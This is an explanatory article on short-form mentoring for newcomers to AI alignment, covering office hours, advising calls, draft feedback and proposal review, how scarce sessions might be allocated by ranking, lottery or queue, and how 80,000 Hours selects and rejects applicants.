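# Office hours, short advising calls and draft feedback for newcomers to AI alignment

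## The services and the people who use them

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and that keep doing so as they grow more capable. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers misuse, security and the rules that companies and governments set for AI. Alignment researchers run experiments on models, examine their internal workings to explain their behaviour, and develop theories about how more capable systems might fail. People who want to join them can ask for small amounts of expert time, through a drop-in session with a researcher, a single call about career plans, or comments on a draft or research plan. This is light-touch mentoring, which is limited to one or a few short contacts and carries no continuing duty to supervise the person's work.

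The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Those figures cover only organisations that describe themselves as AI safety organisations. According to Bene (2026), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, thinks the true total is probably a few thousand higher.

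### Why newcomers look for outside advice

A common way into the field is a fellowship, in which a newcomer spends a few months doing research under a mentor. MATS, one of the best known, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment on the programme's behalf in the discussion *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. A language model did the early screening and scoring that year. Nearly two thirds of applicants (1,399) dropped out before any mentor's team reviewed them.

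These rates make the field look more closed than it is, since the same person may apply to several programmes in a season. Smaller programmes can also be easier to enter. For example, SAIGE, a German group that started in January 2026, took 22 of 69 applicants for mentorship that spring. The number of places has also grown, and Bene cites a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research-fellowship seats for 2026, about twice the whole 2025 headcount. But a fellowship lasts a few months, and each fellow needs a supervisor. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise juniors, even where they had money to hire. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls.

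Rejected applicants often learn little from applying. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field. Most of those professionals had spent hundreds of hours on activities such as applications, courses and conferences. Seven interviewees named the lack of feedback as a problem, and the paper describes candidates who could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time. A short conversation with someone who knows the field might help them find out which, or at least narrow the possibilities.

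Fellowship rejection letters also send people to advisors. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, draws on letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, and many suggested 80,000 Hours. Its author doubts that this helps much, because anyone applying to an advanced fellowship has probably heard of both.

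Other newcomers work outside any programme. In *Research Without Permission*, a 38-year-old building a new career from scratch describes writing about alignment from a desk at home, and speaks to readers who are unsure whether their ideas "count". Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many people work this way. Bene looked for data on how many people seriously pursuing AI safety careers have stable jobs and found none.

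Plenty of written guidance exists. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links, partly to help new researchers get oriented and see the standing criticisms of each approach. Such guidance needs frequent updating. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) revised a list of priorities that was only a year old, citing among other things the spread of autonomous AI agents. Readers also still have to work out which of those 800 links suit their training, savings and visa.

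Some callers want something more basic. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* reports that many of the calls offered to people who responded to the post turned into introductions to AI safety as a whole. Some callers had only a general sense that AI could cause harm. An advisor may therefore speak to a beginner in one call and, in the next, to a policy official with 25 years' experience and many rejections.

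### Four services

**Office hours** are a fixed, announced time when an expert takes questions from anyone who drops in or books. They suit a narrow technical question that has stopped someone's work. For example, a student repeating a published experiment on a smaller model might get a much weaker effect than the paper reported, and want to know whether the cause is the model's size or a bug in the code. A researcher who has run similar experiments may be able to answer in ten minutes.

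The format also works in writing. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. During a themed week there, career advisors from four organisations took questions from anyone in a thread titled *AMA* ("ask me anything"), promising answers only until the end of that Friday. AI Plans, which runs an alignment training programme, has a page of named advisors with links to book appointments "as time becomes available". This is looser than strict office hours, because the advisors announce no fixed time.

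An **advising call** is a one-off video call, usually 30 to 60 minutes, about a person's plans and next steps. A software engineer with eight months of savings might ask whether to spend them on a fellowship application and an independent project, or keep the job and study in the evenings. Kasewa, an advisor at 80,000 Hours who has spoken to about 1,400 people, asks callers about their present job, their motives and the blind spots in their plans. The caller supplies most of the facts, and the advisor often helps by offering a better question. People thinking of founding an organisation have asked more specific questions. *Career Advice for People Thinking about Starting an AI Safety Organization*, a listing for Nonlinear's advisory service, gives the examples of how to get funding and whether to do a PhD first.

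With **draft feedback**, a reader comments on a piece of writing before its author publishes it. For example, someone who has written 3,000 words arguing that a popular method of supervising AI systems will fail might want to know whether the central step of the argument is sound and whether anyone has made the argument before. Much of this writing goes to the EA Forum or to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where many alignment researchers post. Authors on LessWrong have been able to ask an editor for comments.

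**Proposal review** means comments on a planned research project before its author starts it or submits it for funding. For example, a doctoral student who plans to spend three months testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation might ask whether the planned comparison could rule out simpler explanations for any difference. A reviewer who notices a missing control group at this stage saves the student three months of work. If the flaw is found only in the finished draft, the reviewer can only suggest a more modest conclusion.

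### How these services differ from supervision

Light-touch mentoring differs from supervision in how long the contact lasts, who is responsible for the result, and how well the expert knows the person's work.

Advising calls are much shorter than mentorship programmes. A call with Arkose, a nonprofit that advised machine-learning professionals, took 30 to 45 minutes. In *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*, SPAR asks mentors in its part-time remote programme for 2 to 10 hours a week over three months, or about 25 to 130 hours in total. The MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

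Responsibility for how a project turns out is harder to measure. SPAR's mentors take on newcomers partly to get help with their own projects, so a project that goes badly sets the mentor back too. Mentors have reason to notice early that an experiment is going off course, and they have the authority to stop it. An advisor on a one-off call loses nothing if the advice is wrong and may never hear how things went, which also leaves the advisee free to ignore the advice.

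The third test, knowledge of the person's work, matters most for jobs. Teichman's interviewees gave more weight to a reference from someone who had worked directly with a candidate than to credentials, interviews or even publications. Some thought three-month fellowships were too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. If three months can be too short, an advisor who has read a form and talked with someone for forty minutes has little basis for a reference, but can still introduce them to somebody else.

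The tests sometimes conflict. Magnify Mentoring pairs people from underrepresented backgrounds with mentors for a series of meetings. That is long for light-touch help, but nothing in its description makes the mentor responsible for the mentee's work. In such cases responsibility is the best guide, because a person can have many friendly calls and still have nobody whose job is to tell them that the project has gone wrong.

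### AISafety.com's list of advisors

The fullest public list of advising calls is a page on AISafety.com, a directory of courses, events, jobs and funders in the field. Robertson and Elverlin (2025) announced the page on 21 January in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* because, they wrote, many people who wanted to work on AI safety did not know such calls existed. In the EA Forum copy of the announcement, Bryce Robertson credits a call with 80,000 Hours for much of his path to his current job. He also invited anyone in the AI safety community who wanted to offer calls to set up a booking page and fill in a form. He and Elverlin set no qualifications for advisors in the announcement, but they asked users to review them and said the reviews would help decide whom to include and in what order.

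By 16 March 2026 the page, *Advisors*, had 22 entries, 19 active and 3 inactive. A second version with the same date has 24 entries, 21 of them active. The two extra entries are Gergő Gáspár, who directs the AI safety network ENAIS and gives career advice, and a monthly group call that matches volunteers with projects, which is not really an advising call. The site's maintainers change the list often, so either count may be out of date. A 2026 version of the AISafety.com home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, marks the advisor list as updated four days earlier. The table sorts the 19 active entries in the shorter version by what they offer and to whom.

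| Help offered | Audience | Active entries | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | Anyone interested | 5 | 80,000 Hours, AI Safety Quest, Probably Good, Collective Action for Existential Safety, Upgradable |
| Career advice | Experienced professionals | 5 | Successif, Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), High Impact Professionals, Impact Academy, Consultants for Impact |
| Career advice | Narrower groups | 5 | Effective Thesis (students), Impactful Government Careers (UK government), Magnify Mentoring (underrepresented backgrounds), Center on Long-Term Risk (people concerned with extreme suffering), Søren Elverlin (unusual backgrounds) |
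| Technical research advice | Anyone interested | 1 | Gurkenglas |
| Legal or administrative help | People already doing safety work | 2 | Katalina Hernandez, Pip Foweraker |
| Personal and team coaching | Individuals and teams | 1 | Sync Coaching |

Fifteen of the nineteen give career advice. They differ considerably in size and in how easily a newcomer can reach them. 80,000 Hours employs professional advisors and turns some applicants away. AI Safety Quest runs its short "Navigation Calls" with volunteers and asks them for at least three hours a week over six months. The list gives each service one line, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the number of calls on offer. High Impact Professionals, Impact Academy and Upgradable describe programmes rather than single calls.

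The legal and administrative entries are mainly useful to people who already have a project. Hernandez, a lawyer by training, takes questions about European data-protection and AI law and about how to make technical research understandable to regulators. Foweraker helps with grants, tax, budgets and dealing with funders.

Newcomers can choose among fifteen active entries for advice on which career to pursue, but Gurkenglas is the only obvious place to book a call about whether an experiment makes sense. Gurkenglas is an individual who offers help with mathematics, code and alignment research and is generally happy to hold several calls. The closest alternative is Effective Thesis, which helps students strengthen the case for why their research would matter. This overlaps with proposal review, but its entry does not mention checking the methods. The three inactive entries widen the gap. Nonlinear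 and Charity Entrepreneurship advised would-be founders, and Arkose, now closed, was the only service on the list specifically for professors, doctoral students and engineers in machine learning.

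## What a short session could do, and how scarce sessions could be shared out

An hour is too short to teach anyone to do research, so a single session has to work by changing something small in what a person knows or plans. *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*, compiled by Vaidehi, draws on a December 2019 interview in which Hutchinson, an advisor at 80,000 Hours, said she expected most of the value of a typical call to come from "smallish tweaks" to the caller's plans. Her examples show that such changes happen but not how often, and they come from general careers advice, in which alignment is one field among several.

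### Six ways to help

The simplest way to help is to supply a missing fact. A newcomer may not know that a fellowship takes people without a doctorate, or that somebody ran their planned experiment last spring. The advisor has to know the fact and notice that the caller lacks it, since callers rarely ask about things they have never doubted. One of Hutchinson's callers, a strong mathematician, was thinking of studying economics to research which global problems matter most. He also knew about technical AI safety, but had compared the two by general appeal. When he and Hutchinson went through the daily work, they both saw that he enjoyed pure mathematics and that the economics was not much like it. He could have learned this from a good description of the two jobs, if he had thought to read one with the daily work in mind.

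An advisor can also suggest an option the person hadn't considered. Hutchinson describes a policy worker who wanted to try research and ended up in a flexible training programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a programme that people she advised had often never heard of. Making such suggestions takes broad knowledge of what exists more than deep knowledge of any one field. A job board can show hundreds of openings to any number of readers, but readers skip the ones they assume are for somebody else. On 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, credits advising with revealing broader job prospects, despite already being heavily involved in effective altruism. A testimonial on the service's own page is weak evidence about the average caller.

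Catching an error takes the most expertise. The advisor must know the subject well and have seen enough of the plan to find the mistake. A checklist can catch common mistakes, such as a missing control group, but someone who has made an unusual one won't know what to look up. AI tools fall somewhere between a checklist and an advisor. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), programming students got hints from an AI system and could then send a question to a human instructor. They did so 16 times and waited 13.5 hours on average for a reply. Most kept coding while they waited, and about half asked for more AI hints, but they solved the problem before the instructor replied in only a quarter of cases. Instructors took about 18 minutes to reply once they opened a request. The AI hints had already failed on these questions, and stronger models may now leave fewer of them for instructors.

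An advisor can make introductions, which written advice cannot. The advisor must know a suitable person who trusts their judgement enough to give up some time. Zac Kenton, a research scientist at DeepMind, writes on the 80,000 Hours page that introductions played a big part in getting an internship at MILA, an AI institute in Montreal. Hutchinson found it easier to move people into global priorities research than into other fields, because she knew the roles and people there. The team's contacts were mostly in San Francisco, London and Washington, so a caller in Nairobi might have got less from the same hour.

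Some callers already know what to do but have put it off. One worked at a technology company and planned to leave in a couple of years. Hutchinson suggested applying to DeepMind at once, and the caller applied and got a job. To make such a suggestion, the advisor needs to know only that the person is ready and that a suitable opening exists. Text messages can do much of this prompting. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment in which randomly selected New York college students received extra texts and emails about renewing their financial aid. The messages raised the share who filed by the deadline by 6 percentage points in one year and 12 in the next. Applying for a research job takes more nerve than renewing financial aid, but reminders cost almost nothing to send.

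Finally, an appointment forces the caller to prepare. 80,000 Hours sends a preparation document asking about strengths and main uncertainties, and some callers said that answering it was useful in itself. This benefit doesn't depend on the advisor's knowledge. The questions fit on a page, but Hutchinson thought people found them harder to work through alone and suggested that friends do it together. A service can also help people it turns away in this way. In *80,000 Hours one-on-one team plans*, she and a colleague proposed redesigning the application form so that rejected applicants could use their answers to plan and show them to friends or mentors.

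Expert time is therefore most valuable for catching errors and making introductions. Newcomers can get much of the other help a session offers from a reminder, a peer or a worksheet.

### How a session can do harm

An advisor has limited information about the caller. Robert Wiblin, who had also advised for 80,000 Hours, recalled that gathering facts took up much of a 30- to 60-minute call, and that he could still be missing an important one at the end. Callers with many options got a couple of minutes on each. For example, an advisor might tell an engineer to resign and spend six months on a research project without learning that the engineer's visa depends on the job.

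Undue deference makes this worse, because only the caller has the missing facts and a deferential caller may stop using them. Hutchinson found that some callers expected answers she did not have. She had made the same mistake before joining 80,000 Hours, when she thought her future colleagues had the answers and would pass them on. Occasionally, a user had moved from the humanities to the sciences after hearing that they ought to study computer science, which she called "a recipe for burning out". But she thought uncertainty was easier to convey in conversation than in writing.

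An advisor can discourage a caller by being blunt about a plan the caller has grown fond of, and a service can also discourage people by rejecting their applications. In the discussion under the team's plans, one of its members accepted that rejected applicants often feel judged on their ability to help others, although the reviewers have little information about them. Rejected applicants can easily outnumber the people a service helps. If it takes 14 of 100 applicants, the whole benefit would be cancelled if each of the other 86 lost just a sixth of what the average caller gained.

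### The strongest applicant and the one who gains most

If calls went to the most promising people, some would go to people who need no help. Hutchinson said that a call with someone well placed to do important work could be less valuable because "there's less to say".

Suppose three people apply for a call about getting into alignment research. A doctoral student who already works with an alignment group has a 95% chance of getting a research post within two years. A software engineer with one good project and no contacts has a 50% chance. A beginner who first read about the subject last week has a 5% chance. Suppose also that a call multiplies each person's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.65. The student's chance rises by 2 points to 97%, the engineer's by 12 points to 62%, and the beginner's by 3 points to 8%. The engineer gains most from the call, even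 though the student is the most promising applicant and the beginner has the greatest need.

A candidate's promise still matters, because the gain to the field is the change in probability times the value of the work that follows. If the student's research would be worth seven times the engineer's, the student should get the call after all. So a service that favours strong candidates may be betting that the value of researchers' work varies enormously, which is reasonable but different from thinking that strong candidates need advice.

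The student-aid experiment fits this pattern. Athey and colleagues found that sending reminders first to the students least likely to file would have worked very poorly, while starting with the most likely would have worked acceptably. The best rule started with students in the middle. The researchers estimated that messaging half the students this way would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of messaging everyone.

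Need was also a poor guide to who would gain from help in services for jobseekers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a study that found the predicted length of a benefit claim was generally unrelated to how much the claimant gained.

Choosing people by gain is hard, though, because a service has to predict who will gain most. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials, on subjects from job training to acupuncture. Choosing people by predicted gain clearly beat choosing them by need in only one, a trial of smaller school classes. When the researchers gave the model partial access to the actual outcomes, which no real service could have, choosing by gain did better in all five. An alignment service with a few hundred calls a year and no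 control group has much less data to base predictions on. Its advisors can still consider whether they have anything useful to say to each applicant.

### What ranking is worth

Suppose a service has 100 applications and time for 14 calls, and reviewers score every application. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true gain from a call, which measures how widely that gain varies among applicants. Let r be the correlation between a reviewer's score and the true gain. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average can expect to gain rσ more than the average applicant.

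The top 14% of a bell-shaped set of scores lie, on average, 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. This number is the selection intensity, i, and it appears in a table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, where animal breeders are the intended readers. They use the same sum to predict how much a herd improves when they breed only from the best animals. For the service,

average gain of the people picked − average gain of the pool = r × i × σ.

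With r = 0.3, this is 0.3 × 1.59 × σ, or about 0.48σ. Scores that predicted gains perfectly would give 1.59σ. The formula requires scores to be roughly bell-shaped and gains to rise linearly with the score, but the gains need not be bell-shaped.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, but experience with research grants suggests caution about assuming a much higher one. According to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021), reviewers agree so little that whether a proposal is funded depends partly on who reads it. Two reviewers who often disagree about the same applications cannot both be good judges of the true gain. Averaging several reviewers' scores would raise r, but each extra reviewer takes more time.

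Reading applications can take longer than holding the calls. If each application takes 10 minutes to read, 100 of them take nearly 17 hours. If each call takes an hour, including notes, the 14 calls take 14 hours. A service that drew names at random, without reading applications, could hold about 31 calls in the same total time.

Whether ranking or the lottery does more good depends on how unevenly the gains are spread among applicants. If one applicant in ten would benefit, and all who benefit do so equally, then σ is three times the average gain. Ranking would produce about 3.4 successes from its 14 calls, and the lottery about 3.1 from its 31. If one in four would benefit, the lottery would produce 7.7 successes and ranking 6.4. If reading each application took only 3 minutes, the lottery would allow only 19 calls, and ranking would produce more successes in both cases.

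This comparison is somewhat unfair to ranking, because the application form also improves the call. Hutchinson and her colleague thought application forms were a key reason calls with website applicants went well, since the advisor could go straight to the points they could help with. A lottery could get part of this benefit by asking only the winners to fill in a form.

### Lotteries, queues, fees and effort

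Funders that use lotteries usually set a minimum standard and choose at random among the proposals that meet it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the bodies that do this. One objection it raises is that an excellent proposal can lose to one that only just meets the standard. In a junior fellowship scheme, the Swiss funder drew lots only among proposals near the cut-off, where reviewers' scores are often almost identical. An advising service could likewise accept the clearly strong applicants after a two-minute screen and draw lots among the borderline ones. Applicants who lost the draw would also have less reason to think they were not good enough.

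First come, first served is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to read applications, but it favours people who hear about the service early and can book during the advisor's working day. If demand exceeds supply for long, a waiting list forms, and a session in six weeks is too late for someone whose fellowship application is due in two. A service can shorten the list by limiting people to one session each. 80,000 Hours had mostly done this, partly because of its waiting list and partly because the first conversation was often the most useful.

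A small fee, say $20, would discourage people from booking out of idle curiosity, while in principle anyone who expects to gain more than that would still pay. But a newcomer who needs to hear about an unfamiliar option cannot know what the call is worth, and $20 is a much bigger expense for a student in Lagos than for an engineer in San Francisco. Waivers would help, but would add another form to fill in.

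A service can also ask applicants for some work, such as a two-page plan, and see who completes it. Unlike paying a fee, writing the plan has some value to the applicant even if no call follows. But this favours people with free time, and a language model can now write a passable plan in a minute. It also puts off suitable people. 80,000 Hours once interviewed people who seemed well suited to advising but had not applied. Some thought advising was meant for more impressive candidates, and Hutchinson's impression was that they were mostly underconfident. Others had no particular reason for not applying. Ranking applications would have missed both groups, but encouragement might have helped them.

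For calls, a quick screen followed by a lottery among borderline applicants seems a sensible default. Where reviewers have shown that they can spot who will benefit, they could rank applicants more closely instead. Drop-in sessions leave no time for either method, so they are usually first come, first served.

### Waiting at a drop-in session

The cost of a drop-in session is the wait. The simplest model has one expert who serves people in order of arrival. Let λ be the number who arrive per hour and μ the number the expert can serve per hour. The expert is then busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time, which is the load. In the long run, a newcomer finds ρ/(1 − ρ) people ahead on average, and each takes 1/μ hours, so

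mean wait = ρ/(μ − λ).

If the expert spends 20 minutes with each person on average, they can serve three people an hour. At half load, 1.5 people arrive per hour and the mean wait is 0.5/1.5 hours, or 20 minutes. At 80% load, 2.4 people arrive per hour and the mean wait is 0.8/0.6 hours, or 80 minutes. A 60% increase in visitors therefore makes the mean wait four times as long. Queues form even below full load because arrivals bunch by chance, and the expert cannot save idle minutes for busy periods.

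The formula assumes that people arrive independently at a steady rate, that consultation times vary widely (many short, a few very long), and that nobody gives up. It also assumes that the queue has been running long enough to settle, which is false for a two-hour session that starts empty. *Finite-Time Behavior of the Erlang-C Model* (Nguyen, Varma and Maguluri, 2025) gives the speed at which such queues settle. For a single expert, the distance from the long-run pattern shrinks at a rate of (√μ − √λ)² per hour. If the expert can see three people an hour (μ = 3), that distance takes roughly 4 hours to shrink by about two thirds at half load, and roughly 30 hours at 80% load.

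The waits in a short session are therefore much lower than the formula gives. Kaczynski, Leemis and Drew (2012), in *Transient Queueing Analysis*, show how to calculate them for each visitor in turn. Their method gives these averages for an expert who starts with an empty room and serves three people an hour:

| | Half load | 80% load |
|---|---|---|
| Expected arrivals in two hours | 3 | about 5 |
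| Wait of the 2nd visitor | 7 min | 9 min |
| Wait of the 3rd visitor | 10 min | 15 min |
| Wait of the 4th visitor | 13 min | 20 min |
| Wait of the 5th visitor | 14 min | 24 min |
| Long-run wait from the formula | 20 min | 80 min |

In a session this short, closing time can matter more than the average wait, since someone who arrives ten minutes before the end may get no help. Staff also change their behaviour as the end approaches. *Modelling Reactive and Proactive Behaviour in Simulation* (2013) describes a university advice desk open to walk-in visitors from 1 to 4 pm. The receptionist stopped handing out numbers when too many students were waiting, and the advisors sped up to finish the line. Both habits break the model's assumptions, and speeding up gives the last visitors a shorter consultation.

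People are also unlikely to arrive at a steady rate when they all face the same deadline. *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines online office hours in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois. On deadline days in autumn 2021, staff received an average of 875 requests, and students waited 58 minutes for about 5 minutes of help. The next year, the course divided students into two groups with deadlines a day apart. Autumn waits barely fell, but students got about twice as much help. In spring, waits dropped from 39 minutes to about 24. The programming project also changed between the two years, so the split deadlines may not explain all of the improvement.

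People applying to alignment fellowships share deadlines too, so someone hosting office hours can hold extra sessions a few weeks earlier, when applicants still have time to act on the advice. A host can also answer several people at once. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) reports that an ordinary drop-in queue worked for up to about 10 students, and describes software that lets one instructor gather everyone with the same question. Ten newcomers who want to know how to choose a first project could share one 20-minute answer, leaving the rest of the session for people with a bug or a flawed plan.

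## Advising calls: who is accepted and what happens in them

To request a call with 80,000 Hours, applicants first fill in a form, which takes about ten minutes. They name the global problems they think are most pressing and outline the careers they are considering. 80,000 Hours says that a couple of paragraphs of current thinking are enough, so applicants don't need a settled plan. It usually replies within about two weeks, and asks anyone with an urgent decision to mention it on the form.

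Software first assesses each application, using criteria the organisation developed from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When staff are highly confident that the system's decision matches their own judgement, they may let it stand without looking at the application. In many other cases, a staff member also reviews the application. Staff check the system's decisions from time to time, and applicants can email to ask for a second review.

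80,000 Hours has changed its public description of how it handles applications. In November 2025, it wrote in *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* that an AI system might decide some cases without further human review, but also that staff read every application individually. These two statements were hard to reconcile. The 2026 version omits the second and replaces "AI system" with "automated system".

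A system that agrees with staff can still choose the wrong people if the staff do. Records of past calls may help show which accepted applicants benefited, but staff never spoke to most of the applicants they rejected, so they cannot know which of them would have benefited. Calls with a small random sample of these rejected applicants, perhaps 30 a year, would begin to show this.

Successif, which advises professionals moving into AI safety, has a person score applications. Its undated job advert, *Application Scorer*, offers a contractor $30 an hour for two or three hours a week to rate applicants on a weighted rubric and recommend an advising track for each. The contractor needs roughly the knowledge of the field that an introductory course provides. One measure of success in the advert is consistent scoring, which has the same weakness as agreement with staff.

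### How many requests lead to a call

80,000 Hours gave yearly figures in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The table's last column, the call-to-application ratio, is the year's calls divided by the year's applications.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Call-to-application ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31% |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38% |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25% |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19% |
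| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14% |

From 2020 to 2024, applications grew tenfold while calls grew less than fivefold, and the difference between the two rose from 625 to 8,127. In 2024, calls fell by 13% even though applications rose by 19%.

The organisation caused some of this itself. Visits to its website nearly doubled over the same period, so applications per visit rose more than fivefold. In the one-on-one team's plans for 2022 and 2023, Niel Bowerman (now the chief executive) and Michelle Hutchinson described experiments with making the offer of a call more prominent on the site. They wanted to speak with 1,000 people a year by 2023, and expected many more people to fill in the form without getting a call. Many more did, and the team also spoke with more people than it had aimed to.

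The ratio may have fallen because the applicants changed, even if the standard did not. In the two and a half years to mid-2025, the organisation spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships. It then concluded that the advertising was not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and cut back. If some of the people who came through adverts applied for calls that didn't suit them, that would have lowered the ratio.

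The ratio would equal the acceptance rate only if every accepted applicant had exactly one call, in the year they applied, and nobody else had any. Some accepted applicants probably never book a call, which makes the ratio too low. Follow-up calls that need no new application and calls with people the service invited make it too high. A person who applies twice also counts twice. If 15% of the people accepted in 2024 never had their call, the true acceptance rate was about 16%. If everyone accepted had a call but 15% of calls were follow-ups or with invited people, the true rate was about 12%. The organisation describes its figures as current best guesses, and some differ from those in earlier reviews because its tracking has changed.

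### Whom 80,000 Hours wants to advise

For its advising calls, 80,000 Hours looks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and could excel in a challenging career. It also wants them to know the basics of its approach and to be interested in the problems it considers most pressing, especially risks from AI. It says it is much more likely to accept people who have engaged with its recommended reading and listening. Its rule of thumb is that applicants should have done at least one thing from a short list, such as reading its career guide or taking an introductory course on effective altruism. An engineer who came to alignment through technical papers may therefore be less likely to get a call than one who came through the 80,000 Hours podcast, even if both need the same advice.

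In its strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it prioritises people according to how much impact it thinks it can have by helping them into a better career. But most of the published criteria describe a person's ability and outlook, with little about what an advisor could add. This is partly because the organisation believes that a few people have far more impact than the rest in the most important areas, and that these people tend to show potential and a certain way of thinking when young. Its broad audience is English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45.

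Acceptance also depends partly on luck, because an applicant is more likely to get a call if an advisor happens to know of a suitable role or contact at the time.

In early 2025 the organisation moved its main focus to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work). The head of its advising team then told organisers of university groups that it would still speak to people interested in its other top problems, including animal welfare, but that applicants not mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar.

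In its review, 80,000 Hours says that it also raised its general standard for applications, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%. The organisation gives a shortage of staff as one reason for the change. It still expected to hold about 1,400 calls in 2025, slightly more than the year before. The 20% may be a comparison with the number of calls it would have held under the old standard, or calls from other sources may have made up the difference. According to its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, the advisors were aiming for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 1,200 a year.

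By the time of the review, the team had also begun offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, even if they had not applied. Niel and Michelle reported that an earlier effort to approach people who seemed suited to particular careers had been no more effective than talking to website applicants, though they were fairly uncertain. The organisation did not explain why it returned to outreach, but its reasons for reviving its headhunting service in 2023 probably apply here: it knew more people, there were more jobs to fill, and it thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favoured work with quick results.

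In May 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Open position* advertised for advisors who could also take charge of the standard for accepting applicants and of outreach through direct approaches, partnerships, advertising or events. The team hoped to reach more senior people and to find potential founders of new organisations.

### What a rejection means and what it costs

80,000 Hours tells people it turns down that they may still have a very valuable career, and that it has limited information and makes mistakes. It often suggests somebody else to talk to or offers a free book. Rejected applicants are welcome to reapply, particularly if their situation changes. Advisors have also told applicants not to read much into a rejection, and have said that answering the questions on the form is useful even if no call follows.

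Simple arithmetic supports the advice not to read much into a rejection, since most applicants are rejected. Suppose half of all applicants are well suited to alignment research, and the service accepts 14% of applicants without ever accepting an unsuitable one. It then accepts only 28% of the suitable people, and a rejected applicant's chance of being suitable falls from 50% to 42%. Real reviewers are less accurate. If they accept 20% of the suitable people and 8% of the others, the chance after a rejection is 47%.

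Applicants may take a rejection as a verdict on them. In the discussion under the plans that Niel and Michelle posted, one commenter, who admitted to being "kinda bitter", argued that the advising service did slightly more harm than good. The commenter said it was hard not to take a rejection personally, especially for someone who had found the website while unhappy in a job. The commenter also complained of a month's wait for a decision, and thought that the service's prominence made it harder for new services to start. The commenter also objected that the calls went to people who needed little help, such as a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge whose testimonial was on the website.

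Hutchinson answered some of this. She wrote that the testimonials described people as they were a year or two after their calls, and that the "useful things to say" she looked for included introductions and guidance, which a well-qualified person might still lack. She also said that turning people down was the worst part of her job, and that the team had spent a significant part of the previous year looking, without success, for an equally effective model that didn't involve inviting and then rejecting so many applications.

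Another commenter, from a lower-middle-class family and a little-known university, thought the site's recommended careers were realistic mainly for people from elite institutions. The 2026 advising page especially encourages people from underrepresented backgrounds to apply, and says that background can make people less willing to draw attention to their achievements. This may bring in more such applicants, but they still have to meet the same criteria.

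The criticism had some effect. The website used to assure rejected applicants that everyone reading it had what it takes for a high-impact career. A third commenter found this "fake-positive" and suggested admitting how little the reviewers knew. Hutchinson rewrote the passage, and much of her version remained in 2026. The usual wait for a decision is also shorter than the month the first commenter described.

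The claim that applying is useful in itself is harder to assess. At ten minutes each, the 8,127 applications that make up the difference for 2024 would have taken about 1,350 hours, roughly as long as the year's calls at an hour each. Ten minutes is a small loss for one person, but it is also too short for much career planning. A shorter form takes less of a rejected applicant's time but also makes applying less useful. Rejection may do more harm by leading some people to give up on the field, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

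Rejected applicants can now also use an AI advisor that is open to anyone without an application. Addison, Luca and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* and quoted one person who had been disappointed by a rejection and was glad to have the advisor.

### The preparation document

An accepted applicant gets a booking link, chooses an advisor and fills in the preparation document. It covers their strengths, their main uncertainties, what they count as a positive impact, which problems they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. Advisors suggest setting aside about an hour for this. They have also published a blank copy, so anyone can use it without a call.

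Advisors say that callers consistently name the document as one of the most valuable parts of advising. If so, some of the benefit of advising comes from the hour callers spend writing, which takes almost none of an advisor's time. When callers say that advising clarified their plans, some of that clarity may have come from writing the document before the call.

Even if the document is among the most valuable parts of the service, the call could be worth much more. In the interview that Vaidehi excerpted, Hutchinson said that callers sometimes got the most from an introduction, and at other times from a ranking of their options or from something to read. The document and the call may also depend on each other, since the appointment gives people a reason to finish the document, and Hutchinson said that good preparation made a huge difference to the conversation.

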